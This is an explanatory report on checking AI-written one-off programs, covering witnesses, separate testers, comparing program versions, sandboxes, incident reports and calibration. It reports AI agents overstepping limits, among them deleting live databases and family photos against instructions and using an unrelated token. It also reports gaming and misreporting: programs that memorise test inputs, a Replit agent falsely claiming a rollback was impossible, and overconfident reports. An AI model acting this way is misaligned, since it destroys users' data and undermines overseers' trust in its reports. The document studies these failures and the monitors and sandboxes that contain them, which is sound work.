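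The host only needs to see why this ring rules out a plan. They don't need to know how the program works, or that an odd ring exists whenever no plan does. McConnell and colleagues stress that the witness must be simple to check and that the user must also easily understand why it proves the answer.

A witness can even show that an answer is the best possible. Suppose a program says that the shortest route from home to a hotel is 40 km. Adding up the length of the route is easy, but it doesn't rule out a shorter one. The witness is a number for every junction on the map, with 0 for home and 40 for the hotel, such that the numbers at the two ends of any road differ by no more than the road's length in kilometres. Driving along a 5 km road can raise the number by at most 5, so no route can get from 0 to 40 in less than 40 km. A short program can check that every road meets this condition.

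McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most of the problems in an introductory algorithms course. They also prove that any deterministic program can produce a witness in a weaker sense, though the construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct. For many problems, nobody has yet found a convenient witness.

The advantage of a witness over a proof of the whole program is that only the checker has to be right, however complicated or unreliable the program is. The checker is often short enough to prove correct. But a failed check doesn't supply the right answer, so the user must repair the program or try another. The checker also has to start from the user's original input, or it will accept a correct split of an amount the program misread.

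### Which answers can be checked

Many everyday tasks allow at least a partial check:

| Task | What to check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a bill | The shares add up and differ by at most a cent | Who had agreed to pay the odd cent |
| Sorting a guest list | The names are in order, and each appears as often as before | Guests missing from the original list |
| Renaming photographs | The same pictures are still there, and every name follows the pattern | Wrong dates recorded by the camera |
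| Planning a work rota | Every shift has enough people, and nobody works on a day off | Preferences that nobody mentioned |
| Finding the shortest route | The length of the route and the numbers at the junctions | Roads missing from the map |
| Preparing a yearly cost statement | Every cost matches an invoice, and the shares add up to the total | Whether the lease allows each charge |

An answer is easier to check if the program also prints its intermediate results. If Else's program printed only the amount that he and his wife owe, he would have to redo the whole calculation to check it. If it also lists each cost and their share of it, he can compare the list with the invoices. Naziri and colleagues' agent had to work out whether cronie had read a line of a file as a setting or as a job, which cronie doesn't report. The agent therefore wrote a file with 1,000 settings, the most that cronie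 allows, and added the line at the end. An error meant that cronie had counted the line as another setting. For a one-off program, it is easier to ask the assistant to make the program print its intermediate results.

Some calculations take about as much work to check as to do. Adding up a long column of numbers is one example, although a spreadsheet can do the second addition. Partial checks can also mislead if they miss the most likely mistakes, as the quality statistics for Chang's mirror-image proteins did.

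Other tasks have no such check because nobody can write down what makes the answer right. For a summary, a program can confirm that every figure in it appears in the original, but not that the summary kept the important points. For a page layout, it can detect text that overlaps or runs off the page, but a person has to judge whether the page looks good. That takes only a glance, whereas checking a summary properly means reading the original, which is the work the user wanted to avoid.

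## Experiments with a separate tester

A separate tester is a model or person that tests a program without having helped write it. It could stand in for some of the users that one-off software lacks, because it may try things the builder never thought of, such as entering a refund. Usually, though, the agent that writes a program also writes and runs its tests, then reports that everything passes.

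### Why a builder's own tests are weak evidence

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give three reasons not to rely on such a report. One is that the builder may write the program to pass the tests rather than to do what the user asked. If the bill splitter's only test is that 1,000 cents split among three people gives 334, 333 and 333, a program that always returns those three numbers will pass. They cite an experiment in which coding agents did very well on the tests they could see but failed hidden ones, in some cases because their programs had memorised the test inputs.

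The builder may also misread the request and repeat the misreading in its tests. If it wrongly assumes that the total already includes the tip, it will write tests based on that assumption, and the program will pass them all.

Finally, even a builder that understands the request perfectly tests only what it thinks of. Its program may handle refunds correctly but have no tests for them. The missing tests do no harm at first, but if the user later asks for a small change and the assistant breaks refunds while making it, the old tests will still pass.

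Ma and colleagues had AI models write 50 tests for each of a large set of competition problems, and saw signs that the tests shared blind spots with the models' own solutions. The solutions passed these tests easily and did substantially better on them than on the official tests, where those were available. The researchers also found that mistakes in model-written programs cluster more tightly than human mistakes.

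### A tester that starts fresh

Sion and April measured how much a separate tester adds. They used three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Each came with a specification of ten requirements, a correct reference program and a few basic tests. The experiment used 46 planted faults that the basic tests would miss, each a small edit to a reference program. Sion and April wrote the documents service and its faults, and two AI models with no other role in the experiment wrote the other services.

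The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the specification and the basic tests, then wrote its own program and its own tests. A tester then started in a fresh context, without access to the builder's conversation or tests. In the fullest version, it worked in two stages:

1. It wrote tests from the specification alone, and could not change them later.
2. It read the builder's program and added more tests. It also received up to six small changes to the program that its tests had missed, as in mutation testing, and could add tests to catch them.

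Sion and April ran the experiment five times for each service. The table shows the share of planted faults that each set of tests caught.

| Who wrote the tests | Working from | Documents | Bookings | Loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification, basic tests and its own program | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Fresh tester, same model | Specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
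| Fresh tester, same model | Specification and program together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Fresh tester, same model | Specification first, then program | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Fresh tester, GPT-5.5 | Specification first, then program | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The increase from 85.1% to 95.4% was statistically significant (*p* = 0.006, corrected for two main comparisons). Sion and April had registered this comparison before running the experiment.

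The extra faults mostly involved behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. In the documents service, for example, each payment request carries a key so that a repeated request doesn't charge the user twice. The key has to belong to the user, not to one login session, or someone who logs in again and retries could pay twice. The builder got this right in every run but never tested it. One planted fault tied the key to the session, and another did the same to the marker that keeps a user's place in a long list. The builder's tests missed both faults in all five runs, while the two-stage tester caught them in six of the ten cases.

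The two-stage tester caught 220 of 230 faults and the builder caught 196, counting each fault once per run. The tests written from the specification alone caught 213 of the 220, so reading the program added only seven. But the tester that saw the program from the start also did well, so hiding the code doesn't seem essential for catching faults.

Hiding the code was more useful for finding gaps in the specification. Testers that began with the specification alone raised at least one open question in 91% of their runs. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service, including whether a payment key may be empty. The same-model testers that started without the code asked about empty keys in eight of ten runs. The builder, the tester that saw the program immediately, and GPT-5.5 never did. Testers that read the code may not ask such questions because the finished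 program already implements an answer.

### What the experiment leaves open

All 15 of the builder's programs were correct, so the experiment measured whether the tests detected planted faults, not how often a separate tester would catch real ones. It also could not show what happens when the builder misreads the specification, which a second copy of the same model might also misread.

The two-stage tester did better than the builder on only 11 of the 46 faults. The builder did better on one, and they tied on the other 34. On equipment loans, the builder and all the same-model testers caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. GPT-5.5 may have done poorly because it is a weaker tester than Sonnet 5.5, so its result doesn't show that using a different model is pointless.

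False alarms were a bigger problem. If a single failed test had been enough to block a program, the two-stage tester would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. The main cause was a fault in the harness, the software that ran the tests. It called every test without inputs, so tests that needed inputs crashed on every program, including the reference one. In one run the builder worked this out from the error messages and refused to change its program.

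Correcting the harness reduced the number of blocked programs to eight. Only 0.7% of this tester's tests were really wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. At that rate, a set of 100 tests has a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test. Most of the wrong tests required something that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the computer can't encode.

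It therefore makes sense to check whether a failed test is valid before changing the program. In the experiment, the builder learned which input had failed and which requirement this violated, and could reject the complaint if it contradicted the specification. Many of the complaints were unfounded, but none of the programs became incorrect as a result.

A user can try the basic method by opening a new conversation, pasting in the original request without the code, and asking for tests and open questions. This will probably work better than asking the builder to check its own work, which barely reduced the security flaws in Deng and colleagues' experiment.

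### Comparing two versions

A second program can also expose faults. An assistant could write the bill splitter twice, in separate conversations, and run both versions on the same 1,000 bills. If each bill has only one right answer, at least one version is wrong wherever they disagree.

Suppose the programs are wrong on shares *e*₁ and *e*₂ of the inputs, and disagree on a share *q*. Every input on which they disagree counts towards *e*₁, *e*₂ or both, so *q* can't be larger than *e*₁ + *e*₂. Dividing by two gives

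(*e*₁ + *e*₂) / 2 ≥ *q* / 2

If the two versions disagree on 30 of the 1,000 bills, *q* is 3% and their average error rate across the 1,000 is at least half of that, 1.5%. One program may be wrong on all 30 and the other on none, and the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong. It also puts no upper limit on the average error rate, because the programs may make the same mistake on other bills. For example, two copies of the version that rounds down never disagree, so *q* is zero, but both lose a cent or two on two-thirds of the bills they split among three people.

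A disagreement over something the request didn't specify, such as who pays the leftover cent, is a question for the user rather than a fault.

In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), Valentin, Madadi and colleagues apply this idea to AI models. They define a model's "incoherence" on a task as the probability that two programs it writes independently will give different outputs for a random input, and prove that the model's error rate is at least half its incoherence. They had 16 models write ten programs for each task in two benchmarks of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval, and compared the programs on 1,000 inputs. Among tasks where a model's programs had errors, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval.

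More versions helped, as the results for GPT-4o show:

| Programs per task | Faulty tasks detected, MBPP | Faulty tasks detected, HumanEval | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | about half a cent |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | 1 to 1.4 cents |
| 10 | 72% | 70% | 2 to 3 cents |
| 50 | 81% | 82% | 10 to 14 cents |

More inputs helped much less. Going from 100 to 10,000 inputs raised detection on MBPP only from 68% to 74%.

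When Valentin and colleagues found no disagreement, the programs were still wrong on an average of 19% of inputs in MBPP and 5% in HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks. Some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmarks, which can have ambiguous descriptions and incorrect reference solutions.

### Programs that fail together

Comparing programs to find errors is older than AI assistants. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Some engineers also suggested testing two versions against each other and accepting any answer they agreed on. Both methods work best if the versions fail independently.

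*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more, with a carefully checked program supplying the right answers. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the others all succeeded on more than 99% of the tests.

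If program *i* fails on a share *p*ᵢ of the tests, and failures are independent, the chance that two or more programs fail on the same test is

1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ) − Σ *p*ᵢ · Π(1 − *p*ⱼ), with *j* ≠ *i* in the last product

The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. For the students' programs, the formula predicts about 127 shared failures in a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

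About half the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed this on a poor grasp of geometry, not on the specification. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it never works.

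Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. Of 69 programs in three languages, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those had no failures in the million further tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115.

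Many of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. Part of the specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle often contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, but the circle whose diameter joins the two outermost points also contains the third. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

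Ron and colleagues also tried every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures per million inputs dropped from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. But one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, which would have been about 173 without it. Voting therefore protected well against one bad program, but much less against a mistake that many programs shared.

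Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs. If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests at random, they should share 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 failures on average. Significantly more shared failures than expected by chance occurred in 66% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 72% on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed value. Comparing programs is therefore less informative for unusual inputs, which a lone user is also unlikely to try.

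Taking the majority answer of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. With five programs from one model, the share was only 24%. Changing the wording of the prompt or the programming language made little difference. A person who wants a second version to compare should therefore get it from a different model.

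It is unclear whether better models will make such comparisons more useful. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on a different kind of task, pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

If versions disagree, it is better to find out why than to accept the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an example from outside programming, where models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so someone able to judge between the answers could have done much better than the vote. The owner of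 a bill splitter can often judge between the versions' answers by adding up the shares.

### Agents as simulated users

Real users find faults by clicking, typing and noticing when something looks wrong. AI agents can now operate a program in the same way. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this is needed with the example of an assistant that builds a small app for organising a team trip and shares it with twenty colleagues within minutes. If the app loses some sign-ups, the colleagues will be the first to find out.

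One study took 200 real bugs from 200 open-source web applications and gave 15 agents each faulty application, its code and a browser. The instructions named only an area to examine, such as how the project-planning tool Focalboard shares boards between users. The best agent found and fixed 59.0% of the bugs, and nine agents fixed fewer than half. Finding the bugs was harder than fixing them. When five of the agents were given a description of each bug, they each fixed about 96%, compared with 35% to 51.5% without one.

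On average, agents reached the right feature in 75.4% of attempts but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%. Some never took the steps that triggered the failure, and others triggered it without recognising it. In one Focalboard bug, a shared board didn't appear in the recipient's sidebar. All four agents whose work Yao and colleagues examined reached the empty sidebar. Two fixed the bug, GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment, and Claude Opus 5 decided the behaviour was intended because the application's existing tests didn't require the sidebar to change. A simulated user can therefore overlook a silent failure just as a person can, and weak tests can make this more likely.

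Agents also rarely tested in the browser, as a user would, unless they were told to. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the browser in only 2 of 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in 6. The instruction raised GLM 5.3's success rate from 31.5% to 43.5%, but Luna's only from 39.5% to 42.0%. Spending more didn't reliably help. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed 51.5% of the bugs at about 35 cents per task, while Claude Opus 5 fixed 56.5% at about $25.

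These bugs came from established applications, and the researchers chose ones that were hard to find. A new program probably also has more obvious faults, which an agent should find more easily.

*WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 applications made with Lovable. An agent received the request behind each application, wrote a checklist of things to test and tried them in the browser. The checklists covered 60% to 66% of the items that human testers had listed. They covered most of the basic functions but only 40% to 54% of the unstated rules, such as not letting two people book the same room for overlapping times. The best-performing model, GPT-5.1, found a third of the defects, and only about a quarter of the defects it reported were real.

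Newer models have done better when given a human-written checklist. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) shows that, with the human checklist for the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra found 74.6% of the defects, and 55.1% of the defects it reported were real. The improvement may come from the checklist, the newer model or both. A user can supply part of a checklist by writing down a few rules that must never be broken. The user can also check a reported defect by repeating the steps in the browser, without reading any code.

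Agents can find bugs that people miss. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), human testers first looked for bugs in 102 applications that Claude Code had built. Agents then found a substantial number that the humans had overlooked. The researchers repeated the search with several models and confirmed each new bug, until every further report was a duplicate or a false alarm. Working alone, every model tested scored below 43 out of 100 on the finished benchmark. Using several testers, both human and AI, is closer to having many users than relying on one tester is.

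Simulated users seem especially suitable for small programs that several people share, because one agent can play every user. For Waxman's baby schedule, an agent could record a short nap as one parent, then log in as the nanny and check that the next nap has moved. Reproducing the Focalboard bug took nine steps and two accounts, and the person who shared the board would never have noticed it.

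## Incident reports and the use of sandboxes

A separate tester can find faults before anyone relies on a program, but some faults do harm the first time the program runs, and deleting it afterwards doesn't undo the harm. *Single-Use Software*, a blog post about scripts that people run once and discard, gives the example of a script that emails a list of customers, who still have the emails after the script is deleted. Another script might write wrong records to a database, where other programs keep using them as if they were correct. A deleted file may be lost for good if nobody has a copy.

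A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. It is meant to contain the damage from any fault. Most of the documented incidents involve coding agents, which write commands and run them immediately. Each command is a one-off program, often a single line long, that the user may never read.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By the eighth day he was complaining of fake data and changes he hadn't asked for, Tom's Hardware reported. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

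The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". As The Stack pointed out, Replit's introductory documentation already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could recover.

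The agent had access to the live database while doing development work. Lemkin had told it not to make changes, but nothing enforced that instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that the company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollbacks and developing a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change the live code.

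A similar deletion in April 2026 did more harm. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

1. An agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the service. It was the model Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor.
2. It came across login details that didn't match, and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
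3. To do so it needed a token, a secret key that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent the command, and Railway deleted the live database without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.

Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

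Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. He writes that Railway offers no way to restrict a token. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens limited to a single workspace or project did exist, but concedes that it wasn't obvious which kind to choose. These limits mainly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there, so a token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete its data.

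People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to deletions by programs, and now also delays the deletion of backups.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only the test version would be affected, and listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted. But according to Crane, the agent's instructions included such rules, and they didn't prevent the deletion.

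### Small jobs on personal computers

One-off software more often runs on someone's own computer. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others about using AI for mundane tasks after Claude deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus while renumbering pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered the files through Dropbox.

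Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Docker, a company that sells container software, writes that he gave the agent permission to delete only temporary Office files. The agent deleted at least 15,000 family photographs, using commands that bypass the Trash. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that Apple's support staff helped him restore them from iCloud.

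The Mythic Society, which documents ancient inscriptions around Bengaluru in India, had no such copy. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post, the director of its digital archive asked Claude Code in July 2026 to clear an application's temporary files. The agent wrote a one-line command that was meant to find certain folders and, for each one, delete everything in

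*folder*/

A mistake in the quotation marks made the computer fill in the folder's name too early, when it was still blank. The command therefore deleted everything in

/

which is the top level of the whole file system. The deletion ran for about four minutes. An automated safety check twice blocked the agent's own attempts to stop it, and the director finally shut the system down by hand. The society permanently lost about 15% of its records, including the only known photographs of some sites.

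The blog is a secondary source, but a Cursor user describes a similar fault first-hand in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. The user had asked the agent to move a folder to another drive. The move succeeded, and the agent then tried to delete the empty original folder. Misplaced quotation marks turned this into a command to delete the whole drive, and about 200 gigabytes of data disappeared. A reply in *Critical incident*, another thread on Cursor's forum, calls such faults a known problem and advises turning off automatic execution for any command that deletes or moves files.

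Both commands would probably have done the same thing in a sandbox with nothing valuable in it, so one trial run there would have exposed the fault.

### How often this happens

Incident reports can show that a failure is possible and that it isn't confined to one company's agents. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports losing about 240 gigabytes of data to OpenAI's Codex, and *CRITICAL BUG* describes Google's Antigravity wiping a drive. Nobody appears to have checked these forum posts independently, but they describe similar failures.

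Like the collected reports of spreadsheet errors, these incident reports can't establish how often AI agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. If agents ran 100 million sessions over the same period, a complete list would mean that about one session in 530,000 caused damage. If only one case in a thousand became public, the figure would be about one in 530. Cyera and Docker both sell products meant to prevent such damage, which gives them a reason to collect frightening examples.

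Such lists also favour obvious failures, such as a missing drive, over silent ones.

### Limiting what a program can reach

Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Several kinds of sandbox can enforce this.

Every web browser already contains a sandbox. A web page can't open files on the computer unless the user selects them. An assistant can also run a small program in a restricted frame, which is a page inside another page that the browser keeps apart from the surrounding site and its logins. WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that runs in browsers and elsewhere. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can call only the functions its host supplies, so it can't open files unless the host supplies a function for doing so.

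A container gives a program its own view of the computer, with its own files and any folders the user chooses to share, but the program still uses the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A small virtual machine imitates a complete computer and runs its own kernel, which puts a stronger barrier between the program and everything else.

The user can restrict access further in any of these. For his yearly statement of operating costs, Else could let the program read one folder of invoices and write to one empty folder. A network allowlist similarly limits a program's connections to listed addresses.

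| Layer | Harm it limits | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Browser frame or WebAssembly | Damage to the computer's files and misuse of the user's other logins | Many existing tools don't run there, and the user has to hand over each file |
| Container | Damage to anything outside the shared folders | Someone has to set it up and install the tools that the program needs |
| Small virtual machine | The same, with a stronger barrier | It needs more memory and about as much setting up |
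| Access to named files only | Damage to other files, and leaks of their contents | Someone has to know in advance which files the task needs |
| Network allowlist | Leaks to other addresses, and changes to accounts there | Downloads and services such as exchange rates fail until someone allows them |

File limits and network limits guard against different harms. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both, partly because a program with unrestricted network access can send away any private file it can read. Leaks can happen without bad intentions. In one case at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

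Limiting which files the agent could access might have saved PocketOS by keeping the agent from finding the token. A network allowlist would have helped only if it excluded Railway, which an agent working on a service hosted there may well need to contact. In that case, the token itself must not have permission to delete anything.

Least privilege would not have been enough to protect Baude's notes. The program needed permission to change the files to renumber the pages, and that permission usually also lets a program ruin them.

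### Making changes reversible

When a task involves changing something valuable, the user needs a way to undo the changes, or to see them before they happen.

A dry run lists what a program would do without doing it. For the script that renames photographs, this is a list of old and new names. The list takes almost no effort to produce, and it would show any files the script was going to delete. But the user has to read it, which is hard to do carefully with 15,000 photographs. An assistant can help by putting the totals first, such as "412 files renamed, 0 deleted". The program also has to produce the list with the same code that later makes the changes, or the real run may not match it.

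The user can run the program on a copy of the files and replace the originals only after looking at the result. This takes extra storage and a little time, and the copy has to contain the files themselves, not links to the originals. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment in which some folders were only links to the live files. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's version history beyond recovery, and the developer had no remote backup.

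**Snapshots.** A snapshot records the state of files or a database at one moment, so that the user can return to it. Lemkin's rollback relied on one. Returning to a snapshot discards any good work done since. PocketOS was missing three months of bookings until Railway recovered the rest of its data. A snapshot is of little use if the command that deletes the data can also delete the snapshot, as happened at PocketOS. Baude and Davidov got their files back because another company held copies.

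With **staged writes**, the program prepares its changes, but none take effect until the user approves them. Railway's website shows staged changes beside the current state and lets the user discard them one at a time. This approach suits actions that can't be reversed, such as sending emails. A script can save fifty messages as drafts, and the user can open a few before sending them all. However, the program can't finish while its user is asleep or busy.

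A delayed deletion, like Railway's 48 hours, works only if someone notices the mistake in time. People are likely to notice a missing database but much less likely to notice a silent failure. If Else's program overwrote one of last year's figures, he might not find out until he prepared the next statement, long after 48 hours had passed. For small programs, keeping the original input files indefinitely is better protection and usually takes up very little space.

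### How Claude Code runs the programs it writes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) gives an example. A programmer asked the agent to remove one unused working copy of a project and approved its suggested clean-up without proper scrutiny. Thirty seconds later, all 29 of his active working copies were gone, along with any changes he hadn't yet saved to the project's history.

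Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced the text of one request, partway through each session, with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than people using their own files.

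Many users have stopped approval requests altogether. As of June 2026, 5% of those who used the command-line version had a standing rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had broad rules, such as one allowing any Python program. Such a rule is nearly equivalent to allowing any command, because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval requests turned off.

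In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. A separate model checks each of Claude's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude goes back to asking for approval of every action.

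Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic was testing its own product, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Its figures from real use are harder to interpret because they cover only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and because people may use the two modes for different kinds of work. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

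If a check catches 89% of dangerous commands and a long project leads to six of them, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will run, assuming the check catches or misses each one independently. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes personally.

A sandbox sets limits in advance instead of judging each command. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes an optional sandbox in Claude Code that uses the operating system to limit access to files and network connections. According to Anthropic's instructions, on Linux a tool called bubblewrap restricts file access, and network traffic passes through a relay that applies an allowlist. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox reduced approval requests by 84%. The drawback is that someone has to configure each new capability.

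This sandbox covers only the commands that Claude Code runs. Claude Code's built-in file-editing tools and its connections to other services work outside the sandbox, so Anthropic's documentation also describes running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. According to the documentation, a program can still damage any folder it can write to and, if it has network access, leak anything it can read. Isolation also doesn't keep the user's requests private from the company that runs the model.

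Users appear to pay more attention when they are asked for fewer approvals. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of individual commands. Some of this difference must be because a plan contains more to disagree with, but it still suggests that users will read one dry run of a whole task more carefully than forty separate requests.

### A bill splitter with access to money

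An ordinary bill splitter doesn't need access to files, the network or accounts, so it can run in a browser frame that blocks all three without any loss to the user.

Suppose the user also wants the program to collect the money through a payment app. It then needs a network connection and a token for the account. The allowlist can name only the payment service. If the service offers a token that permits requests for money but not transfers out, the program should use it, so that a fault can't empty the account. A limit of, say, ten requests per dinner would also stop the program from sending friends too many requests.

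If the program rounds down, it will split a bill of 1,000 cents into three shares of 333 and send each friend a request for that amount. A sandbox won't stop it, because the requests are within its permissions. Holding the requests for the user to review gives her a chance to notice that the shares add up to 999, and a rule that they must equal the bill would catch the error even if she missed it.

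## Studies of how assistants report uncertainty

A program that has passed its tests and a trial run in a sandbox usually still has some unchecked behaviour. The user can allow for this only if the assistant honestly reports what it did and how sure it is. Measurements from the past three years show that assistants tend to overstate their chances of success and often report work they didn't do.

### Calibration and the Brier score

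Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An assistant that reports 90% confidence in each of 100 programs is well calibrated if about 90 of them are correct, and overconfident if only 60 are.

The Brier score measures the gap between confidence and outcome. For each program, *p* is the stated probability that it is right, and *o* is 1 if it turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the mean of

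(*p* − *o*)²

A confidence of 90% adds 0.01 to the total if the program is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose an assistant writes 20 programs, 14 correct and six faulty. The table compares three ways of reporting its confidence. The last column gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5.

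| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every program | No | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 70% for every program | Yes | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for ten programs (nine right), 50% for the other ten (five right) | Yes | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Suppose an assistant writes 20 programs and 14 of them are correct. If it reports 70% confidence in every program, it is perfectly calibrated, but its user has no reason to check one program before another. If it instead reports 90% for ten programs and 50% for the other ten, and is still calibrated, a user who checks only the ten marked 50% will examine five of the six faulty programs.

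Always stating the average success rate *b* gives a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Researchers use this as a reference to calculate a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the actual score to the reference. The mixed forecasts have a skill score of 0.19, while always reporting 95% gives −0.30.

### Confidence in short pieces of code

In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024), Spiess, Gros and colleagues tested three older models on writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or fragment of text, it produces. Among line completions whose tokens averaged a probability above 90%, only 52% passed their tests.

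These probabilities mainly measure how likely the text is, not whether it does what the user wants. A line that divides a bill and rounds down is ordinary code, so a model may well produce it with high probability.

When asked to state its confidence as a number, GPT-3.5 did worse in all three tests than if it had always quoted the average success rate. Its skill score was −0.92 for completing lines of code, and −0.24 and −0.17 for two sets of short functions.

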